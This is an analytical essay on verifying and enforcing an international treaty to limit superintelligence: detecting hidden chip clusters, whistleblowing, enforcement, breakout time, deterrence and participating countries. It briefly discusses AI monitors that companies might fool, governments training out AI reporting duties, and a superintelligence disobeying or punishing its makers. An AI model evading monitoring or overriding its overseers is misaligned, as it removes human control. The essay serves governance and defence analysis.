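The smallest site in the study has 16 H100s, the most that the MIRI draft lets anyone keep outside a monitored facility. Each chip and its share of the server use about 1 kilowatt, and cooling adds roughly 60%, so the site uses about 26 kilowatts. That is about the same as 20 American households, which practically rules out hiding one in a home.

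Business premises are harder to search. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average. But most businesses use much less power at night, while a training run continues around the clock, so inspectors could visit the buildings whose power use stays nearly constant. In a sample of buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts, only 0.8% typically had an average load above 90% of their peak.

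A site that bypassed its meter would leave a different trace. About 200,000 feeder lines carry electricity to American neighbourhoods, and a power company can compare what enters each line with what its customers' meters record. Any difference beyond normal losses is stolen power. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. The province's electricity company used this method against them and cut the thefts by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that a typical growing site used 20 to 40 kilowatts, about the same as 16 AI chips.

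A small site is difficult to find if it shares an electricity meter with a much larger business. Parshall assumes the business would need to use at least five times as much power as the chips, which leaves about 235,000 businesses in the United States that could host a 16-chip site. Inspectors couldn't tell from the meter which of these businesses had chips, so they would have to visit some at random.

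If k of the hosts have a hidden site, and a visit always finds it, inspectors have a 95% chance of finding at least one when they visit this share of all hosts:

1 − 0.05^(1/k).

A larger training run needs more sites, so it is easier to catch. The first three rows below follow Parshall's estimates for a run that takes two years. The last applies the same method to the MIRI draft's limit:

| Size of training run | 16-chip sites needed | Share of hosts to visit | Visits per year |
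|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 0.2% | 270 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2.3% | 2,600 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 21% | 24,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 78% | 91,000 |

For comparison, the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Parshall's conclusion that the burden is often similar is fair for runs of 10^25 FLOP and above. However, a less favourable assumption about where the sites are raises the number of visits needed at 10^25 FLOP to about 40,000. At 10^24 FLOP, random visits are close to hopeless. An inspector who found 16 chips would also need evidence that they were being used together with chips elsewhere, because 16 chips on their own would be legal.

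A developer who used one large site would be much easier to find. Parshall calculates that reaching 10^27 FLOP in two years would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, assuming a number format in which the chip works twice as fast as in the earlier table. Satellites can detect a data centre of that size, and only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough power to mask one. These sites belong to industries that governments already watch closely, such as oil refining and steel.

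The study covers only the United States and does not consider electricity that a site generates for itself. It also assumes that inspectors can trust the meters, which is reasonable when the American government is looking for a company that has broken the law. But a government running its own secret project could give foreign inspectors false readings or power the site from outside the public grid.

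Grid monitoring would therefore mainly help governments police their own territory. This is still useful under a treaty, because governments could find and shut down illegal private projects instead of tolerating them. To use the method against another state, inspectors would need their own meters on that state's grid and permission to enter thousands of its businesses.

### What people might reveal

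Even a project with well-hidden chips needs people to build and run it. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding staff at Microsoft, and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's first Gemini models. Any contributor to a secret project could tell an inspector about it.

Suppose that each person who knows about a project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. With 287 people, the chance that at least one does so is

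1 − 0.995^287 ≈ 76%.

With only 30 people, the chance of a whistleblower that year is 14%. If fear of the police cut each person's chance to 0.05%, even the larger group would have only a 13% chance of producing one.

A treaty could try to make whistleblowing more likely. Inspectors could meet employees in person at regular intervals, so that a worker who wanted to talk wouldn't have to seek them out. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests offering whistleblowers money, as well as asylum for them and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

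Interviews could expose a hidden project even if the people questioned lie, because they would have to keep their stories consistent with each other. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors question staff. Better lie detectors might help, and Scher favors funding research on them. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend this because governments could abuse the technology. Their caution seems right, since a reliable lie detector would be very useful to any secret police.

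Limits on research are harder to verify than limits on training, because research needs so few chips. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no technique that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help. Eight deal with secret projects, including whistleblowing, search warrants and sting operations. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, such as permanent auditors and software that monitors employees' computers. Another five check how declared chips are used, and the last three try to stop dangerous models, algorithms and data from spreading. Some are easy to introduce but weak, such as having several employees sign a statement that no forbidden research is taking place. Others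 would need years of engineering.

Scher trusts whistleblowers and intelligence agencies most to find secret projects. For declared companies, the favoured method is to have an AI read all their code and report only suspected violations, which would keep trade secrets from human inspectors. Engineers would have to ensure that nobody could fool the AI and that the company showed it everything.

Inspecting the code run in declared data centres would also make secret discoveries less useful. A hidden laboratory might invent a better training method on a few chips, but it would probably need many more to train a powerful model with it. If it used a declared data centre, inspectors could ask where the unfamiliar method had come from. The laboratory could avoid this only by doing the large training run in secret too.

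Making the research illegal would also discourage people from doing it. Scher guesses that worldwide effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. This speculative figure applies to researchers in general, and a government could still pay and protect a few of the best.

AI may soon do most of this research. A secret project would then need fewer people who might reveal it, and it could run as many copies of its AI researchers as its chips allowed. Scher concludes that hidden data centres are also the hardest problem for research limits, because once AI does the research, a project would need only computing power. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain involved, such as managers and maintenance workers. They also suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to report violations, though a government willing to cheat would presumably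 try to remove that training.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet biological weapons program is a discouraging example of how long a state can keep a forbidden project going. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 began as a British proposal that included on-site verification and a ban on research. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text. Cross (2021) reports that American officials thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept inspections.

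At the end of 1971, months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. The work took place at 40 to 50 research and production facilities, many under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight plants stood ready for a major war. Together they could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of receiving the order.

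Outsiders got hints of the secret Soviet biological weapons program. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. Firm evidence came only in October 1989, more than 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, when the director of one of the program's main research facilities defected to Britain.

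Even then, knowing about the programme didn't end it. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 that American and British officials pressed Soviet leaders to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it but repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, and Russia promised access to its military laboratories, but Russian negotiators dragged out the talks until they ended in 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

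The case is strong evidence that a government may sign a ban and ignore it, and that thousands of people can keep a secret when talking is dangerous. It is weaker evidence that inspections don't work, because the convention didn't have any. Inspectors with a right to visit Biopreparat's plants from 1975 might have found something, or at least made the programme smaller and more expensive.

In some ways, a hidden AI project would be easier to detect than a hidden biological weapons program. A laboratory can grow a deadly germ from a tiny sample with equipment that vaccine makers also use. An AI project needs advanced chips, and a country that can't make its own has to buy them from a handful of companies. A large training run also uses as much electricity as a town.

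In other respects it would be harder. Germs can escape and kill people nearby, as they did in Sverdlovsk, but a training run may leave no sign outside the building. Its product is a file that officials could move before an inspector arrived. An AI project would also have to be discovered much sooner. If a defector revealed one after 14 years, the other parties would probably have already learned about it from its results. With enough chips, the final training run might take six weeks, though inspectors would have longer to find the chips, people and electricity it needs.

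The Chemical Weapons Convention was designed to avoid the earlier treaty's mistake. Its members can demand an inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, and that country can't refuse. Scher recommends something similar for AI but notes that no member has ever used this right. Such an inspection is only useful if a government knows where to send the inspectors and is prepared for the dispute that follows.

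### Why inspectors would need several methods

Baker and colleagues propose six methods, since any single one might fail. Security features inside the chips would record what the chips do. Devices on the cables could copy the data that chips exchange, and separate sensors could measure the chips' power use. The other three methods are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues would use satellite images and searches for undeclared sites only as support, because they consider both too easy to evade.

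Each method is called a layer because it is meant to work even if the others fail. A monitoring system is roughly as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors watch declared chips well but are very bad at finding hidden ones, a country that wants to cheat will use hidden chips, and spending more on monitoring declared sites won't help. Each layer therefore has to cover every way of cheating.

The layers can also make one another harder to defeat. To get around the security features inside a chip, a government would need engineers to find a weakness and technicians to exploit it, and any of them might talk. Each extra deception adds more people who could reveal the secret.

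Suppose that whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each have a 30% chance of exposing a hidden project in time. If the chances are independent, the combined chance is

1 − 0.7^3 ≈ 66%.

In the earlier game, that would be just enough to deter a government that put the risk of catastrophe at 1%. But the chances may not be independent. A police state that frightens its scientists into silence, as the Soviet Union did, weakens all three layers together, so the true figure could be much closer to 30%.

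The main reason to want technical layers as well is that threats don't affect sensors, but these layers are the least ready. Baker and colleagues say that governments could probably get around the methods based on chips and sensors until engineers make substantial progress. Some methods would require millions of new devices or changes to chip design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more hopeful about an early start, because inspectors with enough access to a building can often do the job of technology that doesn't exist yet.

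Countries without powerful intelligence agencies would depend on others to find a hidden project. Baker and colleagues suggest that they could trust the United States and China to watch each other, since each has strong reasons to expose the other. This wouldn't help if the two agreed to overlook each other's violations, or if one made a false accusation that nobody else could check.

The six layers are also designed for projects that use thousands of chips over several months, so they would suit a treaty that limited only the largest training runs. The MIRI draft's limits are far lower, and a hidden site with a few hundred chips could break them without reaching the scale that Baker and colleagues set out to monitor. Negotiators could set higher limits, which inspectors could enforce with more confidence, but better algorithms would undermine those limits sooner.

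## What happens when a state refuses to join or breaks the rules

If inspectors find a forbidden project, governments have to stop it. Their options depend partly on whether the state never joined the treaty, left it, or stayed in and cheated. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues sets out much the same escalating responses for all three cases. Diplomacy and sanctions come first, then cutting off AI chips and the machines that make them, and finally sabotage or military strikes, which the draft calls Protective Actions.

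### A state that never joins

An essay by the MIRI Technical Governance Team deals mainly with countries that stay out of the treaty. Diplomacy would begin by offering them the benefits of membership. A country that joined could run useful applications on the members' computing clusters, and richer members would help poorer ones with technical advice and the cost of monitoring.

If a country refused to join, members could restrict trade with it, deny visas to its officials and ban imports of its AI services. The import ban would also help keep members in the treaty. Without the ban, companies in that country could undercut competitors in member states because they wouldn't have to pay for compliance, and those competitors would then lobby their own governments to leave.

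Members would also stop selling the country AI chips and chipmaking equipment. If the United States, China and their allies all took part, an outsider would find it very hard to make its own frontier chips, and those it already had would slowly wear out. Members would check what their own data centres were running to prevent the country from renting computing power there. They would also ban their citizens from funding or carrying out prohibited research anywhere, and researchers who moved abroad to evade this rule would risk arrest.

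These measures would work well against a country with few chips. But a country that already had 100,000 H100s could repeat GPT-6 Astra's training run in nine months, long before the chips wore out. Treaty members would then have to consider launching cyberattacks, seizing the hardware or bombing it. The MIRI team warns that a state might "dash for the finish line" if it thought it could get there before anyone stopped it. Members who doubted they could stop it might abandon the treaty and race too.

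### A state that withdraws

When North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it kept its reactor and its plutonium. The MIRI draft is designed to prevent anything similar. A departing state would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines while the other parties checked that it could no longer build dangerous AI. It would then be a non-party with hardly any chips, and nobody would sell it more.

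If a member state refused to give up its chips, it would be breaking the treaty, and the other members could respond with sanctions or, in the end, with force. This threat might work on a small country, but it is hard to imagine anyone making the United States surrender roughly 30 million H100-equivalents.

Scher and colleagues mention some ways to make leaving a treaty harder. Chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or each side could hold kill switches for the other's clusters. Members could also put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them. These measures wouldn't depend on the departing state's cooperation. But governments would have good reason to refuse them, because a rival could use them to shut down a country's AI during an unrelated quarrel.

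### A state caught cheating

Under the draft treaty, any party can accuse another of violating it. The accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the treaty's council orders a challenge inspection, the country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. The council can then demand closer monitoring, order the country to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions.

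The United States and China must both consent to each of these decisions, so if China accused the United States of cheating, the United States could block both the inspection and the finding that it had cheated. MIRI's earlier draft, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, used majority voting, so the United States could not have blocked either one alone. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have had seats but no veto, which would make that version fairer but much harder to persuade Washington and Beijing to accept.

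The later draft lets any party with credible evidence get around the veto by taking Protective Actions on its own. The council reviews these actions afterwards. If the United States or China cheats, enforcement therefore depends on whether the other is willing to sabotage the cheater's AI project.

### Breakout time

Sanctions usually take years to hurt, so they are of little use against a project that needs only months. Breakout time is how long a state needs to get a forbidden capability once it decides to break an agreement. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy, where it usually means how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal was meant to keep Iran's breakout time to at least a year.

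Other countries can stop a project only if

time to detect it + time to respond < breakout time.

Leaving AI chips in existence shortens breakout time because the state can skip the slowest step, getting chips. The table shows only training time, assuming the chips run at 40% of full speed. The last column assumes a dangerous system would need ten times as much compute as GPT-6 Astra.

| H100-equivalents available | Run the size of GPT-6 Astra's | Run ten times as large |
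|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9 months | 7 years |
| 600,000 | 45 days | 15 months |
| 4.4 million (all of China's) | 6 days | 2 months |

The draft's complaints procedure also takes about six days to get an inspector into a site. A real breakout would take longer than six days, since China's chips are scattered and many are weak. But a government that expelled the inspectors and took over its own data centres could still finish before sanctions had any effect. Other governments would know at once that something was wrong but would have very little time to respond. If the project was hidden, they might spend most of the breakout time finding it.

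Scher and colleagues considered having governments scrap both the existing chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would leave plenty of time to intervene. They decided against it because people would lose the AI they already use, and fewer governments would sign. They are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the treaty would be enough. But with so many chips left, governments would have to be willing to go from a complaint to sabotage within weeks.

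### Deterrence without a treaty

States could also threaten sabotage without any treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state wouldn't make an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, because it would know that its rivals would wreck the project. The rivals would begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who wrote the paper, think this threat should support treaties rather than replace them, because they expect states to break treaties that have no threat of force behind them.

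MAIM depends on three premises: rivals can see the project, they can damage it, and they will do so in time.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than supporters of MAIM admit. A state may find every data centre a rival has and still not know that the engineers inside one have discovered a much better algorithm. It might then miss a dangerous project or bomb a harmless one. Supporters can reply that the largest American and Chinese sites are impossible to hide, and that thousands of people work on frontier models, which gives spies many chances to learn about them. A state threatening sabotage also doesn't need evidence that would satisfy an international council. This reply is fairly strong for today's giant projects but gets weaker as the compute needed for a dangerous system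 falls.

The damage might not last, because a developer can keep copies of its weights on ordinary drives in several cities and its researchers will remember their algorithms. *Against racing to AGI* adds that projects may become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, which would leave missiles as the only credible threat. Supporters can answer that rivals could attack power supplies and cooling, wait for the repairs, and attack again. But repeated attacks between nuclear powers could easily escalate, and *Against racing to AGI* concludes that MAIM would probably slow AI development without stopping it permanently.

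The hardest premise to believe is that a government would act in time. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, also doubts the comparison with nuclear deterrence, because a nuclear launch is a single, unmistakable event, while AI improves in many small steps, none of which clearly justifies a war.

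On the other side, Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba. They think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if it could see that a rival's AI was already improving itself very quickly, though by then the government might have only days to act.

Deterrence doesn't require certainty. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, and the chances are independent, all three hold with probability

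0.8^3 ≈ 51%.

In the earlier game about cheating, a 51% chance of being stopped would deter a government that put the risk of catastrophe at 5%, but not one that put it at 1%. A state caught cheating was assumed to lose only 50. A state that believed a threat of war would expect to lose far more, so a lower chance of being stopped would deter it.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to critics by arguing that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if a rival's AI seemed to endanger their survival. They see the practical choice as whether to make those threats more stable. This argument strongly supports setting up hotlines and keeping data centres away from cities, but it is weaker support for relying on sabotage, since governments might be too slow or too frightened to carry it out.

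### Would a treaty make these threats safer?

A treaty would make it much clearer what provokes an attack. Under MAIM, each government decides privately when a rival has gone too far. The MIRI draft sets a public limit of 10^24 FLOP and gives an accused state a chance to explain. A state that attacked would have to publish its reasons, name its targets and say what would make it stop. It could not use the attack to seize territory or change the target's government. The other parties would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack. Scher and colleagues say they spelled out these rules, which similar agreements leave unstated, because clear threats deter better and are harder to abuse.

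The same clause could also make war more likely. The draft treats any unauthorised breach of the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a company that trained a mediocre chatbot with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could give other countries a reason to attack. The response has to be necessary and proportionate, but the attacker is the first to judge whether it is. The council can't rule against the United States or China without that country's consent, so either could attack a weaker country on thin evidence and block any finding that the attack was wrong.

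Threats can also undermine inspections. If a government thinks other parties will use inspectors' reports to choose targets, it has a reason to keep the inspectors out. The other parties would then know less about its projects and have more reason to fear them.

A treaty would probably make threats safer between countries that can seriously hurt each other, because both would think hard before acting and both would benefit from clear limits. A small country with no powerful ally might be safer without the clause.

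### The law on striking a project

The UN Charter bans the use of force, but Article 51 protects the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments take this literally and say a state must wait until the attack begins. Others say it may strike first if an attack is about to happen. They often cite the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces burned in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that self-defence required a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". In 2002 the Bush administration claimed a right to act even earlier, before a threat had fully formed, but few governments accepted this.

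The MIRI draft relies on Article 51 and asserts that self-defence against superintelligence may require acting first. But a training run isn't an armed attack, and the draft would allow force even against a state that was only about to start training. That requires something close to the Bush administration's reading of the right to self-defence. The draft's supporters could argue that a finished superintelligence might be impossible to stop, so the last chance to defend oneself comes before any attack. This is a serious moral argument, but governments have made similar arguments about many weapons, and most lawyers would worry about what else it could justify.

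Only a state that had joined the treaty could be said to have agreed to such attacks in advance. Even then, lawyers would dispute whether that agreement still counted if the government objected at the time of the attack, since the UN Charter overrides other treaties that conflict with it.

The UN Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force against any "threat to the peace", so it doesn't have to wait for an attack. A resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The Council therefore can't authorise action against any of those five, which include the two countries most likely to build superintelligence. They can also veto action against their allies, as Russia did in March 2024 when it ended the work of the UN experts who monitored the sanctions on North Korea.

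### The nuclear record

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Most experts partly credit the treaty for this, though nobody can know how many countries would have built a bomb without it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. The MIRI team wants its own agreement to be at least as widely accepted as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the team also thinks a single reckless superintelligence project could kill everyone, so by its own reasoning that level of acceptance would not be enough.

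**North Korea** joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors' measurements suggested that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. It announced its withdrawal the next year, suspended the withdrawal after talks with the United States, and in 1994 agreed to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and new reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council responded with sanctions, and North Korea tested five more bombs by 2017.

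Scher and colleagues at MIRI present North Korea as a good example of how the world can deal with a state that breaks such norms. This is an odd choice because North Korea built nuclear weapons, and the team accepts that the penalties didn't stop it. The treaty was better at giving warning. Inspectors found the problem 14 years before the first nuclear test, and a later deal held back plutonium production for eight of those years. Cutting off supplies might work better for AI, because most countries can't make their own AI chips, whereas North Korea could make its own plutonium. It is also unknown whether bombing the reactor in 1994, which the Clinton administration considered, would have worked or started a war.

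Iraq was a party in good standing to the Non-Proliferation Treaty when Israeli aircraft destroyed its Osirak reactor, near Baghdad, in June 1981. International inspectors had been monitoring the site. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack but imposed no sanctions on Israel. Iraq then began a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium, and inspectors uncovered its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the attack made Saddam Hussein more determined to get a bomb. Defenders of the strike say that it delayed an Iraqi bomb, and Iraq never did get one. But the war also interrupted the programme, so the outcome doesn't show which side is right. The case is also weak evidence about what would happen if a state attacked a nuclear power, because Iraq could not retaliate with anything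 comparable.

**Iran**, a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970, is the most recent case. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to it. Iran later enriched uranium far beyond the deal's limits. On 12 June 2025, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that Iran had broken its inspection obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined the attack nine days later.

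*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, an Associated Press story on Naharnet, reports that as of November 2026 inspectors hadn't been able to visit any of the Iranian sites bombed in June 2025. They could not confirm what had happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for perhaps ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency normally checks such material every month. Inspectors had been due to see a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the attacks began, and 17 months later the agency still didn't know the plant's exact location.

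The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. By June the United States and Iran had signed a preliminary deal to end the war, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026), but Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) described the American war as ongoing in October. In November Iran told the IAEA that talks about monitoring could not resume while President Trump was threatening its nuclear sites. Iran was still a party to the treaty on 23 November, when the head of its parliament's national security committee said that members were ready to urgently pass a law on leaving it, as reported in NEWSru.co.il's *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора* (2026).

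The attacks on Iran badly damaged its nuclear programme, but inspectors also lost most of their knowledge of it as a result. An attack on a data centre could have the same effects on an AI project, and model weights would be easier to hide than uranium. Nobody knows what Iran would have done if it had not been attacked. It has always denied wanting a bomb, but the IAEA and Western governments say it had an organised weapons programme until 2003.

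Other governments will probably notice that the United States bombed Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, and has not bombed North Korea since it acquired them. Two cases prove very little, and even before then North Korea could threaten Seoul with artillery. But a government with a secret superintelligence project might still conclude that finishing it quickly is the safest option.

### A data centre in a nuclear-armed country

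Members of an AGI treaty might have to decide whether to attack a suspected superintelligence project in a nuclear-armed country that has refused to join. Suppose satellites find an undeclared site there with about 100,000 H100-equivalents, which the country had no duty to declare because it isn't a party to the treaty. Intelligence agencies put the chance that the site is a superintelligence project at 80%. The other 20% covers innocent explanations, such as a commercial data centre that the armed forces happen to guard.

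Let h be the chance that a real project of this kind ends in catastrophe, k the chance that an attack stops it, and w the chance that the attack starts a nuclear war. If a nuclear war would be as bad as the catastrophe, attacking reduces the total danger only if

0.8 × h × k > w.

If h is 10%, a missile strike with a 70% chance of stopping the project is worth the risk only if the chance that it leads to nuclear war is below 5.6%. If members put that chance at 10%, they should not launch the strike. Covert sabotage might have only a 20% chance of success, but it would be worth trying if the chance that it leads to nuclear war was below 1.6%.

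Even if better evidence made the agencies completely certain, the limit for the missile strike would rise only from 5.6% to 7%. If members instead raised h from 10% to 30%, the limit would rise to about 17%, and the strike would look justified. So governments that agree about the site could still disagree sharply about whether to bomb it, because they differ on how dangerous superintelligence is. Someone who considers human extinction far worse than a nuclear war would accept an even higher risk.

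The 80% also matters for a different reason. If members attacked five such sites over the years, each on 80% evidence, the chance of hitting at least one innocent site would be

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%.

Intelligence agencies' estimates could also be badly wrong. In 2002 American intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its banned weapons programmes. The United States invaded the next year and found no stockpiles.

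In this example, members would have some time, since a site of that size would need nine months for a training run like GPT-6 Astra's. They could show the government their evidence privately, ask for a visit, and offer chips for permitted uses or a security guarantee in return. They could also cut off spare parts and prepare to sabotage the site if talks failed. Refusing a visit would be weak evidence of guilt, since nuclear powers rarely welcome foreign inspectors. If the site had four million chips, members might have to decide within days, before they could learn much more.

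### Punishing a project that succeeds

All these responses have to come before the project is finished, because a state with a superintelligence might no longer fear sanctions or missiles. *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) suggests that the superintelligence itself could still punish such a state. Governments, companies and the public would declare in advance that anyone who breaks an agreement on AI should lose more than they gain. Future AI systems would learn of this declaration from their training data. If a state then cheated and built a superintelligence with roughly human values, the system would recognise the treachery and might refuse to reward its makers, or might punish them.

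Suppose that secretly winning is worth 100 and the superintelligence would impose a penalty of 150. Leaving aside the risk of catastrophe, cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of the penalty is above two thirds. If the chance is only 20%, cheating still has an expected value of 70. Manheim claims only that the declaration would shift incentives "at least marginally". It would require few resources and no inspectors, and it could reinforce whatever treaty governments agreed on.

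Manheim answers the objection that a superintelligence might not care about broken promises by arguing that its makers would be foolish to build such a system, since they couldn't trust it either. This is probably right about a system that doesn't respect any commitments. But a government planning to dominate others would want a system that is loyal to it and indifferent to everyone else, and it would try to train out any wish to punish its own leaders. If the training worked, the declaration would have no effect. If the training failed, the government would have a superintelligence that disobeyed it, and other countries would have to hope that it punished only the leaders who cheated and not the people they governed.

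## Which countries must join, and what governments have agreed so far

An AGI treaty would need to include the few countries that could build superintelligence, the few that make AI chips, and enough of the countries that nobody could force to stop developing it. It could work without most of the world's countries. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but not to limit what either of them builds.

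### Who has to be in

The United States and China matter most because they are the most likely to build AGI. If either stayed out, the other would have little reason to hold back, which is why MIRI's draft treaty gives both a veto.

All other countries together have about 8 million H100-equivalents. A country with 1% of the world total, or about 440,000, could repeat GPT-6 Astra's training run in two months. Few countries have that many yet. But the world's stock grows about 3.3-fold a year, so a country that has 0.3% of it now and keeps that share would reach 440,000 in about a year.

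American companies own many of the chips outside the United States, which makes those chips easier for the US government to control. In 2025, for example, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, enough to power roughly 5 million H100s. The American companies that run such a site are subject to American law, and the US government decides whether to license the export of the chips. But the buildings are on Emirati soil, and a host government that wanted its own superintelligence could seize them. A treaty would therefore need to include the countries that host large data centres as well as those whose companies own them.

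Taiwan is on the list because of TSMC, South Korea because of its memory-chip makers, and the Netherlands because of ASML. Japan also supplies many of the chemicals and machines that chip factories use. None of these countries is close to building superintelligence, but inspectors would need their help to count chips as they leave the factory.

Taiwan is an awkward case because Beijing claims the island and would refuse to let it sign a treaty as a state. Taiwan ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty before losing its seat at the United Nations in 1971, but the IAEA still inspects its reactors under an arrangement that includes the United States. The agency calls its relations with the Taiwanese authorities non-governmental, which China tolerates. Chip inspectors could probably work in Taiwan under a similar arrangement.

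The remaining group is the seven nuclear powers other than the United States and China. Russia has few AI chips and can't make advanced ones, so it is unlikely to build AGI. But it could shelter a project or buy smuggled chips for one, and no one could predict with much confidence how it would respond if a data centre near Moscow were bombed. India may matter more in the long run, because it has far more engineers and a fast-growing data-centre industry. It refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because the treaty gave five countries a privileged status, and it would object to a two-member council for the same reason.

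### Could two countries bring in the rest?

The optimistic argument is that a deal between the United States and China would solve most of the problem. Together they have over 80% of the computing power. They are also the largest trading partners of nearly every other country, and they could cut off almost any country's supply of new AI chips. A third country would then have to give up trade with both superpowers to pursue a project it would probably lose anyway.

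The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with an agreement between two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, which submitted identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva in August 1967. Other countries bargained for changes, and 62 of them signed on the first day in July 1968. But France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, didn't join until 1992. A treaty on superintelligence would need every essential country to join much sooner than that.

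Getting nearly everyone is also different from getting everyone. Suppose that 15 other countries could each host a dangerous project within a few years, and that each has a 95% chance of joining, independently of the others. The chance that all of them join is

0.95^15 ≈ 46%.

Pressure from both superpowers would raise each country's chance of joining, and if that chance were 99%, the chance of all of them joining would be 86%. The decisions would also not be fully independent, since a country is more likely to join if its neighbours have. Still, a deal between the two main builders would leave perhaps one or two countries that are hard to persuade, probably ones with nuclear weapons or a powerful protector.

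An agreement between the United States and China would remove the two AGI projects most likely to succeed. The world could then spend the next couple of years on the hard cases, with the two strongest countries on the same side. That seems much better than trying to recruit 190 governments while the United States and China race.

### Starting with the middle powers

Other people want middle powers to form a coalition without waiting for the United States and China. Middle powers are countries with money and influence that are not superpowers, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. They are exposed to both dangers and have almost no chance of winning the race to superintelligence, so they would give up little by leaving it. Members could ban superintelligence at home, promise to help any member that a superpower punished, and invite other countries to join.

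They would also have bargaining power. If the Netherlands stopped exporting ASML's chipmaking machines to any country that kept racing to build AGI, and South Korea stopped exporting memory chips, the supply of new frontier chips would soon stop.

That would slow the race without stopping it, because the chips already in use would keep running. It would also require governments to defy the United States at considerable risk. South Korea and Japan rely on the American military for their defence, and ASML's machines contain American parts. The Dutch government gave in to American pressure over ASML's exports in 2019.

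Treaties that began without the great powers have had mixed results. Canada led the campaign for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which more than 160 countries joined. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, although the ban increased the stigma against landmines everywhere. After Russia invaded Ukraine, five of Russia's European neighbours decided to leave the treaty. No country with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty banning them.

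Middle powers might still help by drafting a treaty, training inspectors and agreeing to report their own chips. A finished draft would save time if an accident frightened the superpowers into negotiating. But a coalition that included neither of the main AI builders couldn't prevent superintelligence unless its members would use their leverage over chipmaking, and so far none has proposed doing so.

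### American and Chinese talks from 2024 to September 2026

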